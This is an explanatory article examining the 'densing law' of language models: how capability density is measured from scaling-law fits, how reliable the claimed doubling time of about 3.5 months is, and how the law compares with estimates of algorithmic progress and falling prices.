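# The Densing Law: Does the Capability of Language Models per Parameter Double Every Three Months?

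## How capability density is defined and measured

The densing law is an empirical claim about how quickly language models improve relative to their size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM family of small models, proposed it in *Densing Law of LLMs* (December 2024). They calculated each model's capability density, which is the size a standard model would need to score as well on a set of tests, divided by the model's actual size. Among 29 openly available models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. An extended version, with 51 models and a doubling time of 3.5 months, was the cover article of *Nature Machine Intelligence* on November 20, 2025, as Tsinghua University reported in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

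In practice, the claim means that about three months after a leading open model is released, developers can match it with a model half the size. The claim's reliability depends on the standard model, because nobody can measure a model's density directly.

### Parameters, tokens and scaling laws

A language model predicts text using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to improve the predictions. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from about one billion to 405 billion for the models discussed here. Models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers also measure training data in tokens. A base model has been trained on general text but not yet tuned to follow instructions.

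During training the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. Perfect foresight would give a loss of zero. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. The most widely used form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

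where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. E is the irreducible error, the part of the loss that no model can remove because language is itself partly unpredictable. DeepMind's estimate of 2022 drew on over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. The same two quantities give the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which is roughly 6 × N × D.

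Developers normally use a scaling law to predict how well a large model will perform, based on the results of training small ones. Xiao and colleagues used one in reverse, starting with a model's performance and calculating how large a reference model would have to be to match it.

### From a test score to an effective size

Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters gets a certain score on a test, and a reference model would need 12 billion parameters to get the same score. The model's effective parameter size is then 12 billion and its density is 12/4 = 3. In symbols, for a model with N parameters and score S,

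ρ = N̂(S) / N

where ρ is the density and N̂ the effective parameter size. A 4-billion model that only matched a 2-billion reference model would have a density of 0.5. A high score does not guarantee a high density, because actual size is in the denominator. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open models in 2024, yet several smaller ones were denser.

N̂ is hard to estimate from a single curve of test score against model size. Small reference models mostly perform at the level of random guessing on the tests that matter, so their scores can't be used to predict how a larger model would do. Their loss still improves smoothly with size, so Xiao and colleagues joined two curves, one from size to loss and one from loss to score.

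For the size-to-loss curve they fitted

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

Xiao and colleagues measured the loss only on the answer to each test question, given the question, rather than the usual average over general text. They left out the loss on the question because how well a model predicts its wording has little to do with whether the model can answer it. In a multiple-choice test, the loss on a single answer letter is unstable because it depends on one token, while the loss on the text of the correct option ignores the wrong options. They therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write out reasoning steps for every test question, and measured how well each reference model predicted the reasoning together with the final answer. They did the same for mathematics, where most datasets come without worked steps. The drawback is that the loss partly reflects how closely a model's predictions match GPT-4o's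 way of writing a solution.

The loss-to-score curve is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

The constants c, γ, l and d again come from a fit. At high loss the score stays near chance, and at very low loss it levels off near the maximum.

With both curves in hand, the calculation runs in reverse. The model's score gives the loss that a reference model with that score would have,

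L̂ = l − (1/γ) · ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

and the loss gives the size:

N̂ = ((L̂ − b·D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

Many combinations of model size and training data produce the same loss, so the calculation needs a fixed amount of training data, D₀, which Xiao and colleagues set at 1 trillion tokens. Effective parameter size is therefore the size a reference model would need to match the evaluated model's score if it were trained on 1 trillion tokens. The calculation uses the evaluated model's score rather than its loss, which is convenient because losses are not directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently.

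The scores came from five benchmarks then widely used: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for logical reasoning, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. Xiao and colleagues preferred results published in developers' technical reports to new measurements. They compared only base models, partly because instruction-tuning data may resemble the test questions, but acknowledged that many developers now also mix such data into general training.

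### The reference models

The size-to-loss curve is based on six small models, all trained on the text collection used to train MiniCPM-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the same group. Each size was trained at six lengths, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The token counts below are calculated from those ratios.

| Parameters | Layers | Tokens, shortest training | Tokens, longest training |
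|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 million | 8 | 52 million | 0.3 billion |
| 31 million | 12 | 0.3 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 106 million | 18 | 1.1 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 245 million | 24 | 2.5 billion | 14.7 billion |
| 477 million | 30 | 4.8 billion | 28.6 billion |
| 828 million | 36 | 8.3 billion | 49.7 billion |

These models are of little use for estimating the loss-to-score curve, so Xiao and colleagues used finished MiniCPM-3 models and snapshots saved during their training. The models range from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters.

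OpenBMB, the open-source community that works with the Tsinghua group, has released the six small models so that others can check the results. Its model card, *DensingLaw-ScalingModels*, describes them as a "ruler". The card differs from the paper in presenting loss as a function of training compute alone, so that a tenfold cut in data could always be offset by a tenfold increase in parameters. The paper's formula has separate terms for size and data, which do not trade off so simply. The two versions could therefore assign different effective sizes to the same score.

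By convention, the reference models have a density of 1, but strictly this holds only for hypothetical members of the family trained on 1 trillion tokens. The real 828-million-parameter model was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, so its loss is higher than the curve predicts for a model of its size trained on 1 trillion, and the formula gives it a density below 1.

The convention relies on what Tsinghua University calls the core hypothesis, that models of different sizes have the same density if they are made by the same process and fully trained. Without it, density would reflect a model's size as well as how well it was made. The hypothesis is in tension with another claim in the 2024 paper, where Xiao and colleagues wrote that developers can raise the exponent α through better data, algorithms and architecture. If a new family of models has a higher α than the reference family, its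 density cannot be the same at every size. For illustration, with plentiful data, an exponent of 0.33 against a reference exponent of 0.30 would make a model's density rise by about 26% for each tenfold increase in its size. In that case, a single density for a whole generation of models is an approximation that works better over a narrow range of sizes.

### How far the reference curve can be trusted

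Chan and Sturgeon (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, called the densing law "suspicious", partly because its authors calibrated density on "a family of tiny in-house models". The largest was trained on about 50 billion tokens, so the 1-trillion-token setting extends the curve 20-fold in data. The 12-billion-parameter reference model in the worked example is also 14 times the size of the largest model in the size-to-loss fit. Training it would take about 290 times the compute of the largest run.

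Recent work on scaling laws shows that predictions can be unreliable when extrapolated this far. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the performance of a 268-million-parameter model well, though it was about eight times larger than any model in the fit. Further beyond the fitted range, independent estimates diverged, mostly because they gave different values for the irreducible error. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) used four published sets of training runs to search for all the curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. At 300 times the largest training compute, roughly the distance in the example, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves.

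Those factors come from other models, from a formula with one more constant, and partly from imperfect optimisation in the standard procedure, so they are not error bars for the densing law. Better optimisation does not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but still differed 75-fold. Reporting a single fitted curve without the alternatives therefore makes it look more certain than it is.

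Xiao and colleagues left out the constant E, the irreducible error, so in their formula the loss would fall to zero with enough parameters and data. That seems implausible for worked solutions, which a writer can always phrase in more than one way. In *MiniCPM*, Hu and colleagues (2024) did include such a constant in an earlier fit for the MiniCPM models, which used almost the same design of six sizes and 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. Omitting the constant tends to make the fitted exponents too small. For instance, if half of the loss at some point is irreducible, a pure power law fitted to the total loss will show only half of the true exponent there.

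Effective size is more sensitive to changes in loss when α is small, because the last step of the calculation subtracts the data term from the loss and raises the remainder, which depends on model size, to the power −1/α. If α is 0.3, a 10% reduction in that remainder multiplies the effective size by 1.4. If α is 0.1, the same reduction multiplies it by 2.9. The model with density 3 would move to 4.3 in the first case and 8.6 in the second. These values are again illustrative, though the average α in the fit by Hu and colleagues was 0.29, close to the 0.3 used here. That fit was for loss on ordinary text, and the exponent for loss on answers may be different.

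An error in the opposite direction is also possible, because very small models are hard to train well. Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and found that 7.9% of them came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They needed 256 combinations per size to get an accurate scaling law. The smallest reference model has 5 million parameters, which is in the range where a poor choice of settings does the most harm. If the smallest models did worse than they could have, the fitted curve is too steep, α is too large, and the densities of good models come out too low. The group had some protection against this, because Hu and colleagues had used a method of setting up models under which the best learning rate stayed at about 0.01 while model size rose tenfold.

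Fixing the reference model's training data at 1 trillion tokens causes another problem. A LessWrong commenter on the post *densing law of llms* pointed out that some models already train on 18 trillion tokens, so a reference model restricted to 1 trillion must be very large to match them. Even an infinitely large reference model has a loss of b·D₀^(−β), so a score that requires a lower loss has no effective size. As models approach this limit, small improvements in score produce enormous gains in density. Chan and Sturgeon asked why the law is about parameters and not compute, given that developers can improve a small model just by training it for longer.

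Scores near the top of a benchmark have a similar effect, because the sigmoid is flat there. The change in loss for a rise from 98% to 99% of the attainable range is about 18 times as large as for a rise from 50% to 51%. A one-point difference that would be noise in the middle of the scale can therefore shift a model's density substantially. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmarks will need to be replaced regularly as models master them.

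Xiao and colleagues tested their method once on models outside the fit. They fitted the loss-to-score curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions well. This is evidence for the sigmoid. It is also somewhat reassuring because Lourie and colleagues warn that loss is a dependable guide to capability only among models with the same training data, which the MiniCPM-3 models did not all share. But the test used the measured losses of the two large models, so it did not check whether the six small models could have predicted those losses. That prediction is the step that requires a long extrapolation.

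MiniCPM-3-4B can be used as a rough check on the whole method. The reference models were trained on its text collection, so under the core hypothesis its density should be near 1, but the reported value is about 3. Training on more than 1 trillion tokens could account for some of the difference. The final stage of training could also contribute. In an experiment with an earlier 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues added high-quality instruction data at that stage and raised the MMLU score from 44.6 to 50.9, with the same tuning afterwards. A reference curve that underestimates performance at 12 billion parameters would also produce a value of 3, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

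Xiao and colleagues generally answer doubts about the measure by saying that density is relative. They claim only to compare models with one reference family, not to measure intelligence per parameter in any absolute sense. This answer is sufficient for many errors. If the curve makes every effective size twice too large, for example, all densities double and the growth rate stays the same. An error in α does change the growth rate, because it stretches or compresses the differences between models. For a given improvement in loss over time, the doubling time is proportional to α, so with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.3, density would appear to double in two thirds of the time. Xiao and colleagues themselves noted that the growth rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than its speed, and the precise figure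 of 3.3 months is specific to this way of measuring density.

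## The trend across open models and how well it holds up

### The fitted trend

Xiao and colleagues estimated the density of 29 base models, beginning with Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023. Most earlier open models scored too poorly on the five benchmarks to give a meaningful result. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would match its score. Two 2024 models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the group's own MiniCPM-3-4B, had densities of about 3.

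The law concerns the highest density that any model had reached by a given date. Xiao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this maximum:

ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

Here t is the number of days since Llama-1's release, A is the growth rate and B sets the starting level. The doubling time is ln(2)/A. The paper reports two slightly different results. Its opening summary has A ≈ 0.007, or a doubling time of 99 days (about 3.3 months), with an R² of about 0.93, where R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The main text has A ≈ 0.0073, or a doubling time of 95 days, with an R² of 0.912. The difference is minor, since density would grow 13-fold in a year at the lower rate and 14-fold at the higher one.

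The journal version gives a slightly longer doubling time of 3.5 months, which means 11-fold growth a year. Its sample runs to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University. Some of the added models came out after the first paper, so the trend has held over a short period of new data.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that density began to grow 50% faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They measured this on MMLU alone, with models going back to GPT-3. The growth rate A rose from 0.0048 to 0.0073, which shortened the doubling time from 144 days to 95. They attribute the change to increased investment and a larger supply of good small open models. The evidence for the acceleration is weaker than for the main trend because it depends on one benchmark and on older models with low scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing yields 25%, and near that level a small difference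 in score greatly changes the estimated density.

### Comparing models with equal scores

One check on the trend avoids the reference models and their uncertain curve altogether. Two models with the same score S have the same effective size, so the ratio of their densities is

ρ₂/ρ₁ = (N̂(S)/N₂) / (N̂(S)/N₁) = N₁/N₂

The effective size cancels. If a later model matches an earlier one at half the size, it has twice the density, whatever the reference curve looks like. For two releases separated by a time Δt, the doubling time is

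T = Δt · ln(2) / ln(N₁/N₂)

In one such pair, given by Xiao and colleagues, MiniCPM-2.4B, released on February 1, 2024, performed about as well as Mistral-7B, which the French company Mistral had released 127 days earlier. Mistral-7B has 2.9 times as many parameters, so the doubling time is 2.7 months. This estimate rests on a short interval and on a pair chosen by the developers of the smaller model. Training on test-like material may also have raised MiniCPM's scores, since adding instruction data late in training raised the MMLU score in the MiniCPM experiment described earlier.

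A longer comparison starts with Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023 with a reported MMLU score of about 69%. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, reached about 70% in June 2024, and its Qwen3-4B base model reached about 73% in April 2025.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Size ratio | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MiniCPM-2.4B | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 months |
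| Llama-2-70B | Qwen2-7B | 10.7 | 9.2 | 3.3 months |
| Llama-2-70B | Qwen3-4B | 21.4 | 17.5 | 5.2 months |

The comparison agrees well with the law up to mid-2024, but over the full 21 months the doubling is noticeably slower. If the doubling time had been 3.5 months, a model of about 1 billion parameters would have matched Llama-2-70B by April 2025. The estimate of 5.2 months based on Qwen3-4B is a little too long, because that model scored somewhat higher than Llama-2-70B. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same series scored about 63%, and interpolating between the two Qwen3 models suggests that about 2.9 billion parameters would have been enough to match Llama-2-70B. That shortens the estimated doubling time to 4.6 months.

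Llama-2-70B was probably not the densest model of its time, since developers can rarely afford to train their largest models as thoroughly as their small ones. Measuring growth from a model below the maximum density overstates how fast the maximum grew, so the true slowdown on MMLU may be larger. The trend may have been different on the other four benchmarks.

### The effect of fitting the maximum

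The maximum density to date rises when a denser model appears and never falls, so it tends to go up as developers release more models, even without real progress. Only the few models that set records affect the line, and an R² above 0.9 is easier to reach with a quantity that can't fall. Chan and Sturgeon accused the paper of using "several statistical tricks" to make the result look more significant, though they did not list them.

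Measured density rose more than 30-fold from Llama-1, or about five doublings. By a rough calculation, chance could explain about two of them. If density had never improved, and models varied around a constant level with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the best of 29 models would be about four times as dense as a typical one. Using the maximum is reasonable for a claim about the best model available at each size. It probably exaggerates the growth rate, but it can't account for the trend on its own.

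Inflated scores are a bigger concern, because a model whose score overstates its ability is more likely to set a record. The analysis included scores reported by the models' own developers, who have some freedom to choose favourable prompts and settings. Many developers also know which tests their models will be given.

### Training towards the tests

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, without using the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as legitimate but found that it distorts comparisons between old and new models. They ran 56 base models through the same evaluation software, so they did not rely on self-reported scores. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points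 higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, and neither was statistically significant. Older models gained far more from this practice, and some that had scored no better than guessing now scored well above that level. Newer models had apparently already done much of this practice. In reports from late 2023 onwards, developers mention including instruction data in general training, rewriting text as questions and answers, and choosing data mixtures by their effect on benchmarks.

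Memorised answers are a less likely explanation. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when each possible answer was scored by the probability the model assigned to it, but they gained one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The group also found the problem in BBH and the hardest MATH questions, so it affects at least three of the five benchmarks behind the densing law.

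Density may have kept growing despite these results, because they compare models at equal training compute rather than equal size. A newer model with the same number of parameters and much more training data could still be better after the adjustment. In a further experiment that is more informative about density, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave task practice only to the older models. Their sizes stayed the same, but their MMLU scores rose by 8.6 points on average.

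Scores from the Llama-2 family allow a rough conversion of that gain into model size. Their MMLU score rises from about 45% at 7 billion parameters to 69% at 70 billion, or about 7 points for each doubling in size. Task practice therefore raises effective size by a factor of about 2.3, equivalent to four months of progress at the rate in the journal version. That is a substantial share of a trend measured over about two years, but most of the increase remains after subtracting it. Because the gain is available only once, it would have raised the measured growth rate while the practice was spreading, but it can't add much after most developers have adopted it. It may explain part of the acceleration on MMLU.

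Later work supports Xiao and colleagues' decision to compare only base models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with fine-tuned versions of it. The fine-tuned versions initially scored 27% higher on average, but the difference almost vanished once reinforcement learning had made the base model equally familiar with the task. However, models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead.

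Excluding tuned models does not protect against test questions that leak into general training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models released in 2026, after the period covered by the densing samples. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, let it continue past its answer, and checked whether it wrote out other test questions. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the full question and the reference answer.

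| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| MBPP | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| BBH | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| MATH (500 questions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first to last of the four models in average score across 20 benchmarks. This correction is severe, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised, but the detection method misses leaks that a model does not reproduce word for word. Leakage on this scale would especially distort a measure based on the maximum, since one contaminated model can set the record.

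Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that contamination makes their estimates less accurate and said they planned to use newly written tests. Until someone repeats the analysis with such tests, it is hard to say how much of the growth rate comes from better preparation for the old tests.

### How long the trend can continue

Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold "for a considerable period" because heavy investment in language models will continue. They add that AI systems that can do research could make density grow even faster. Investment is a good reason to expect further progress, but it is no particular reason to expect the doubling time to stay constant.

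An exponential trend this fast soon leads to implausible results. If density kept doubling every 3.5 months, a model with about 5.2 million parameters would match Llama-2-70B by July 2027. The smallest reference model is that size, and it performs at the level of guessing. Experiments recounted in Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggest that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 5.2 million parameters could then hold at most 2.6 megabytes of facts.

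Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, argues that this limit already affects current models. Training can teach a small model to reason or write code better, but the model can't work out the founding year of an obscure university by reasoning. If the year could be any since 1500, a model needs about nine bits to store it. Improved training methods should therefore do little to increase the number of such facts that a model of a given size can recall.

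To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as founding years and the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and later excluded 89 flawed ones. Larger models knew more, with accuracy rising by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li then fitted a formula that separates the effect of size from the effect of release date:

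accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(N) + β₂ · months

In this analysis, doubling a model's size adds about 0.045 to its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of only 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Taken at face value, that rate means effective size doubles about every three years. Even the top of the interval implies a doubling time of nearly 14 months.

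Li applied the same formula to scores that developers had published on other tests. At a fixed model size, scores rose quickly on difficult science questions and barely moved on short factual ones.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
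| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

If each doubling in size adds 7 points, as in the Llama-2 family, the MMLU figure corresponds to a doubling time of about a year. This estimate reflects the average across models rather than the growth of the maximum. It is also probably too long, because extra size adds fewer points when scores are already high. Still, it is further evidence that the 3.5-month rate does not describe MMLU over the longer period.

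In a LessWrong post, Chan and Sturgeon checked an earlier version of Li's study, which covered 96 models and found a change of −0.0010 a month where the law predicted a gain of 0.0117. They repeated the analysis with controls for developer and model family, without the models Li had used to set the difficulty levels, and under two scoring rules. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero.

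They also found serious flaws. Of the 1,400 questions, 131 were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, the answer key placed Cape Simpson in Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Li's code also replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description. These problems greatly changed Li's estimates of the size of closed models, but the trend stayed flat. Li accepted the criticism, explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and then revised the study. The results for 100 models come from the revision.

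Refusals could still hide some progress. Li's revised scoring gives no credit for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so it may understate the knowledge of newer models if they refuse to answer instead of guessing. The earlier version deducted points for wrong answers, which favoured cautious models, but its trend was also flat, so refusals are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Li says the finding falsifies the densing law. Chan and Sturgeon disagree, arguing that the law was never meant to cover the recall of facts. Their objection is largely right, since Li accepts that the law holds for reasoning and other skills. But Xiao and colleagues did measure factual knowledge in part, through MMLU, and benchmarks that gave more weight to knowledge would probably show slower growth in density.

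## Comparison with training compute and prices

A denser model is cheaper to run, because each token takes fewer operations, but training it may take just as much compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so halving N and doubling D leaves it unchanged. Density can therefore rise quickly while the training compute needed for a given capability barely falls.

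For example, Meta reported slightly better MMLU results for Llama-3-8B, released in April 2024, than for the much larger Llama-1-65B, released in February 2023.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | about 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | about 67% |

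In this comparison, density rose eight-fold in 14 months, doubling every 4.6 months, while training compute rose by about a third. Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density mainly to larger and better training datasets, citing the token counts of the Llama models as an example.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much the extra tokens contributed on their own. With the constants DeepMind estimated in 2022, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as a 48-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, corrected those constants in 2024, and with their values the equivalent model has only 18 billion parameters. Longer training alone would then have raised density by a factor of 2.3 to 6. The rest of the eight-fold gain would have to come from better data and methods, or more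 training on test-like questions.

Developers accept long training runs because they save money each time someone uses the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model ten-fold takes roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute. At that rate, a model an eighth the size of Llama-1-65B should have taken at least eight times as much compute to train. Meta needed only a third more, which supports the lower figure for the effect of longer training and leaves more of the improvement to be explained by the other causes.

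There is also a theoretical argument that density should rise as compute grows. Zhang (2025), in *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics*, describes training as the gradual learning of many patterns, from the strongest to the faintest, and defines density as the number of learned patterns per parameter. For a model with P parameters and training compute C,

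density ∝ C^s / P^(1+s)

where s is a positive constant that depends on the data and on how the model learns. If P stays fixed and compute grows exponentially, density does too. However, the result depends on model size growing slowly. If developers increase P in proportion to the square root of C, as they roughly would to get the lowest loss for their compute, density rises only when s is above 1. In the simplest case that Zhang considers, s is below 1. The theory therefore fits developers who keep their models small and train them with more and more compute. For them, rising density is partly a result of higher spending.

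### How fast the required training compute is falling

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the computation needed for a given result, excluding the effect of better hardware. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and another standard text collection. They modified the scaling law so that parameters and data both become more effective over time:

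N_eff = N · e^(g_N·t)  and  D_eff = D · e^(g_D·t)

Here g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates, and their sum is the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year.

In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues divided the improvement between pairs of older and newer models into its causes. Better use of data always contributed at least six times as much as better use of parameters, whereas the densing law counts both kinds of gain, along with the effect of extra data, as growth in effective parameters. They also warn that their results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

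Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which current language models use. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and data. According to Tadepalli, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 6,930-fold, of which only 2.6-fold was independent of scale. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore not be a good guide to progress in models small enough for a phone.

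A later estimate covers the same period as the densing law. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute F:

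capability = k · ln(F) + b

The constant k is the gain from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers used 12 models from three Llama families, because models within a family differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

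The uncertainty is large, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year. Much of it comes from k, since the Llama 3.1 family implies a 20-fold fall while the two earlier families imply 4- and 5-fold falls. When the researchers followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9-fold. That approach is closer to the densing law, which also follows the most efficient models.

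### Catching up and moving the frontier

Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ because they measure different things. Some measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Others measure frontier progress, which is the improvement in the best possible model for a given amount of compute. Catching up is often easier because later developers know that the result is possible and can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one (distillation).

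The densing law mainly concerns catch-up. Google distilled Gemma-2-9B, one of the two densest models in the first paper, from a larger Gemma model. Gemma-2-9B's density does not reflect the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason.

A LessWrong analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 included them and found much faster progress. It measured capability with an average of ten benchmarks compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models. For each of a series of thresholds on this index, the author fitted a trend to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median fall in the compute needed to reach a threshold was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds the author trusted most was 57-fold. Ho and colleagues had tried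 a similar calculation in an appendix and got about 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 400, but considered the method unreliable.

One commenter objected that the high figures were due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which later models could easily improve on because their developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author repeated the analysis without the two models, which reduced the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

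Results for individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the average depends heavily on how the thresholds are weighted. Newer models may have been trained more towards the tests, and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Underestimating a model's compute can also set a false record, as an inflated score can in the densing law. Still, the commenter agreed that catch-up had been much faster than 3-fold a year. For the following year, the author predicted a 20-fold fall and the commenter about 13-fold.

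### Prices

If a smaller model can do the same work, that work should cost less. Xiao and colleagues present this as a corollary of the densing law and support it with prices. In December 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By August 2024, Google charged $0.075 for Gemini-1.5-Flash, which performed better. The price fell 266.7-fold, and Xiao and colleagues calculate that it halved about every 2.6 months.

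Two endpoints are a weak basis for a rate, because the result depends heavily on which prices are chosen. OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 for $2 per million tokens in March 2023, so more than a third of the decline, on a logarithmic scale, happened in the first three months. Google's $0.075 was the price for input tokens only, and output tokens cost $0.30. The halving time is 6.2 months if the calculation starts in March 2023 and uses Google's output price.

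Prices also depend on hardware, software, competition and how much profit a company is willing to give up. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that prices fell faster than density rose and attribute the difference to more efficient systems for running models. Google has not disclosed the size of Gemini-1.5-Flash, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of its low price is due to higher density.

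In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used far more data and measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Their largest sample, for the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming, although the programming sample had only 21 prices.

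To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which leave little room for high profit margins because many companies can offer them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that prices fell about 3-fold a year. Tadepalli reports that the fall on GPQA Diamond was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

Hardware-adjusted prices are a useful check on the densing law, because smaller models should make the same work cheaper even on unchanged hardware. If density grows 11-fold a year and models write answers of the same length, these prices should fall at a similar rate. The observed fall is much slower, but the rate also depends on the level of performance. Across all models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A single yearly rate does not show this variation,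 and the densing law's rate may also vary with the level of performance.

### Longer answers and density by inference compute

Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but the best models became larger and generated more text. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress with higher spending on running the models.

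The compute needed to produce an answer is roughly

F = 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters used for each token and T is the number of tokens in the answer, including any reasoning. A model with a quarter of the parameters that writes eight times as many tokens needs twice the compute, even though its density has quadrupled if it gets the same score.

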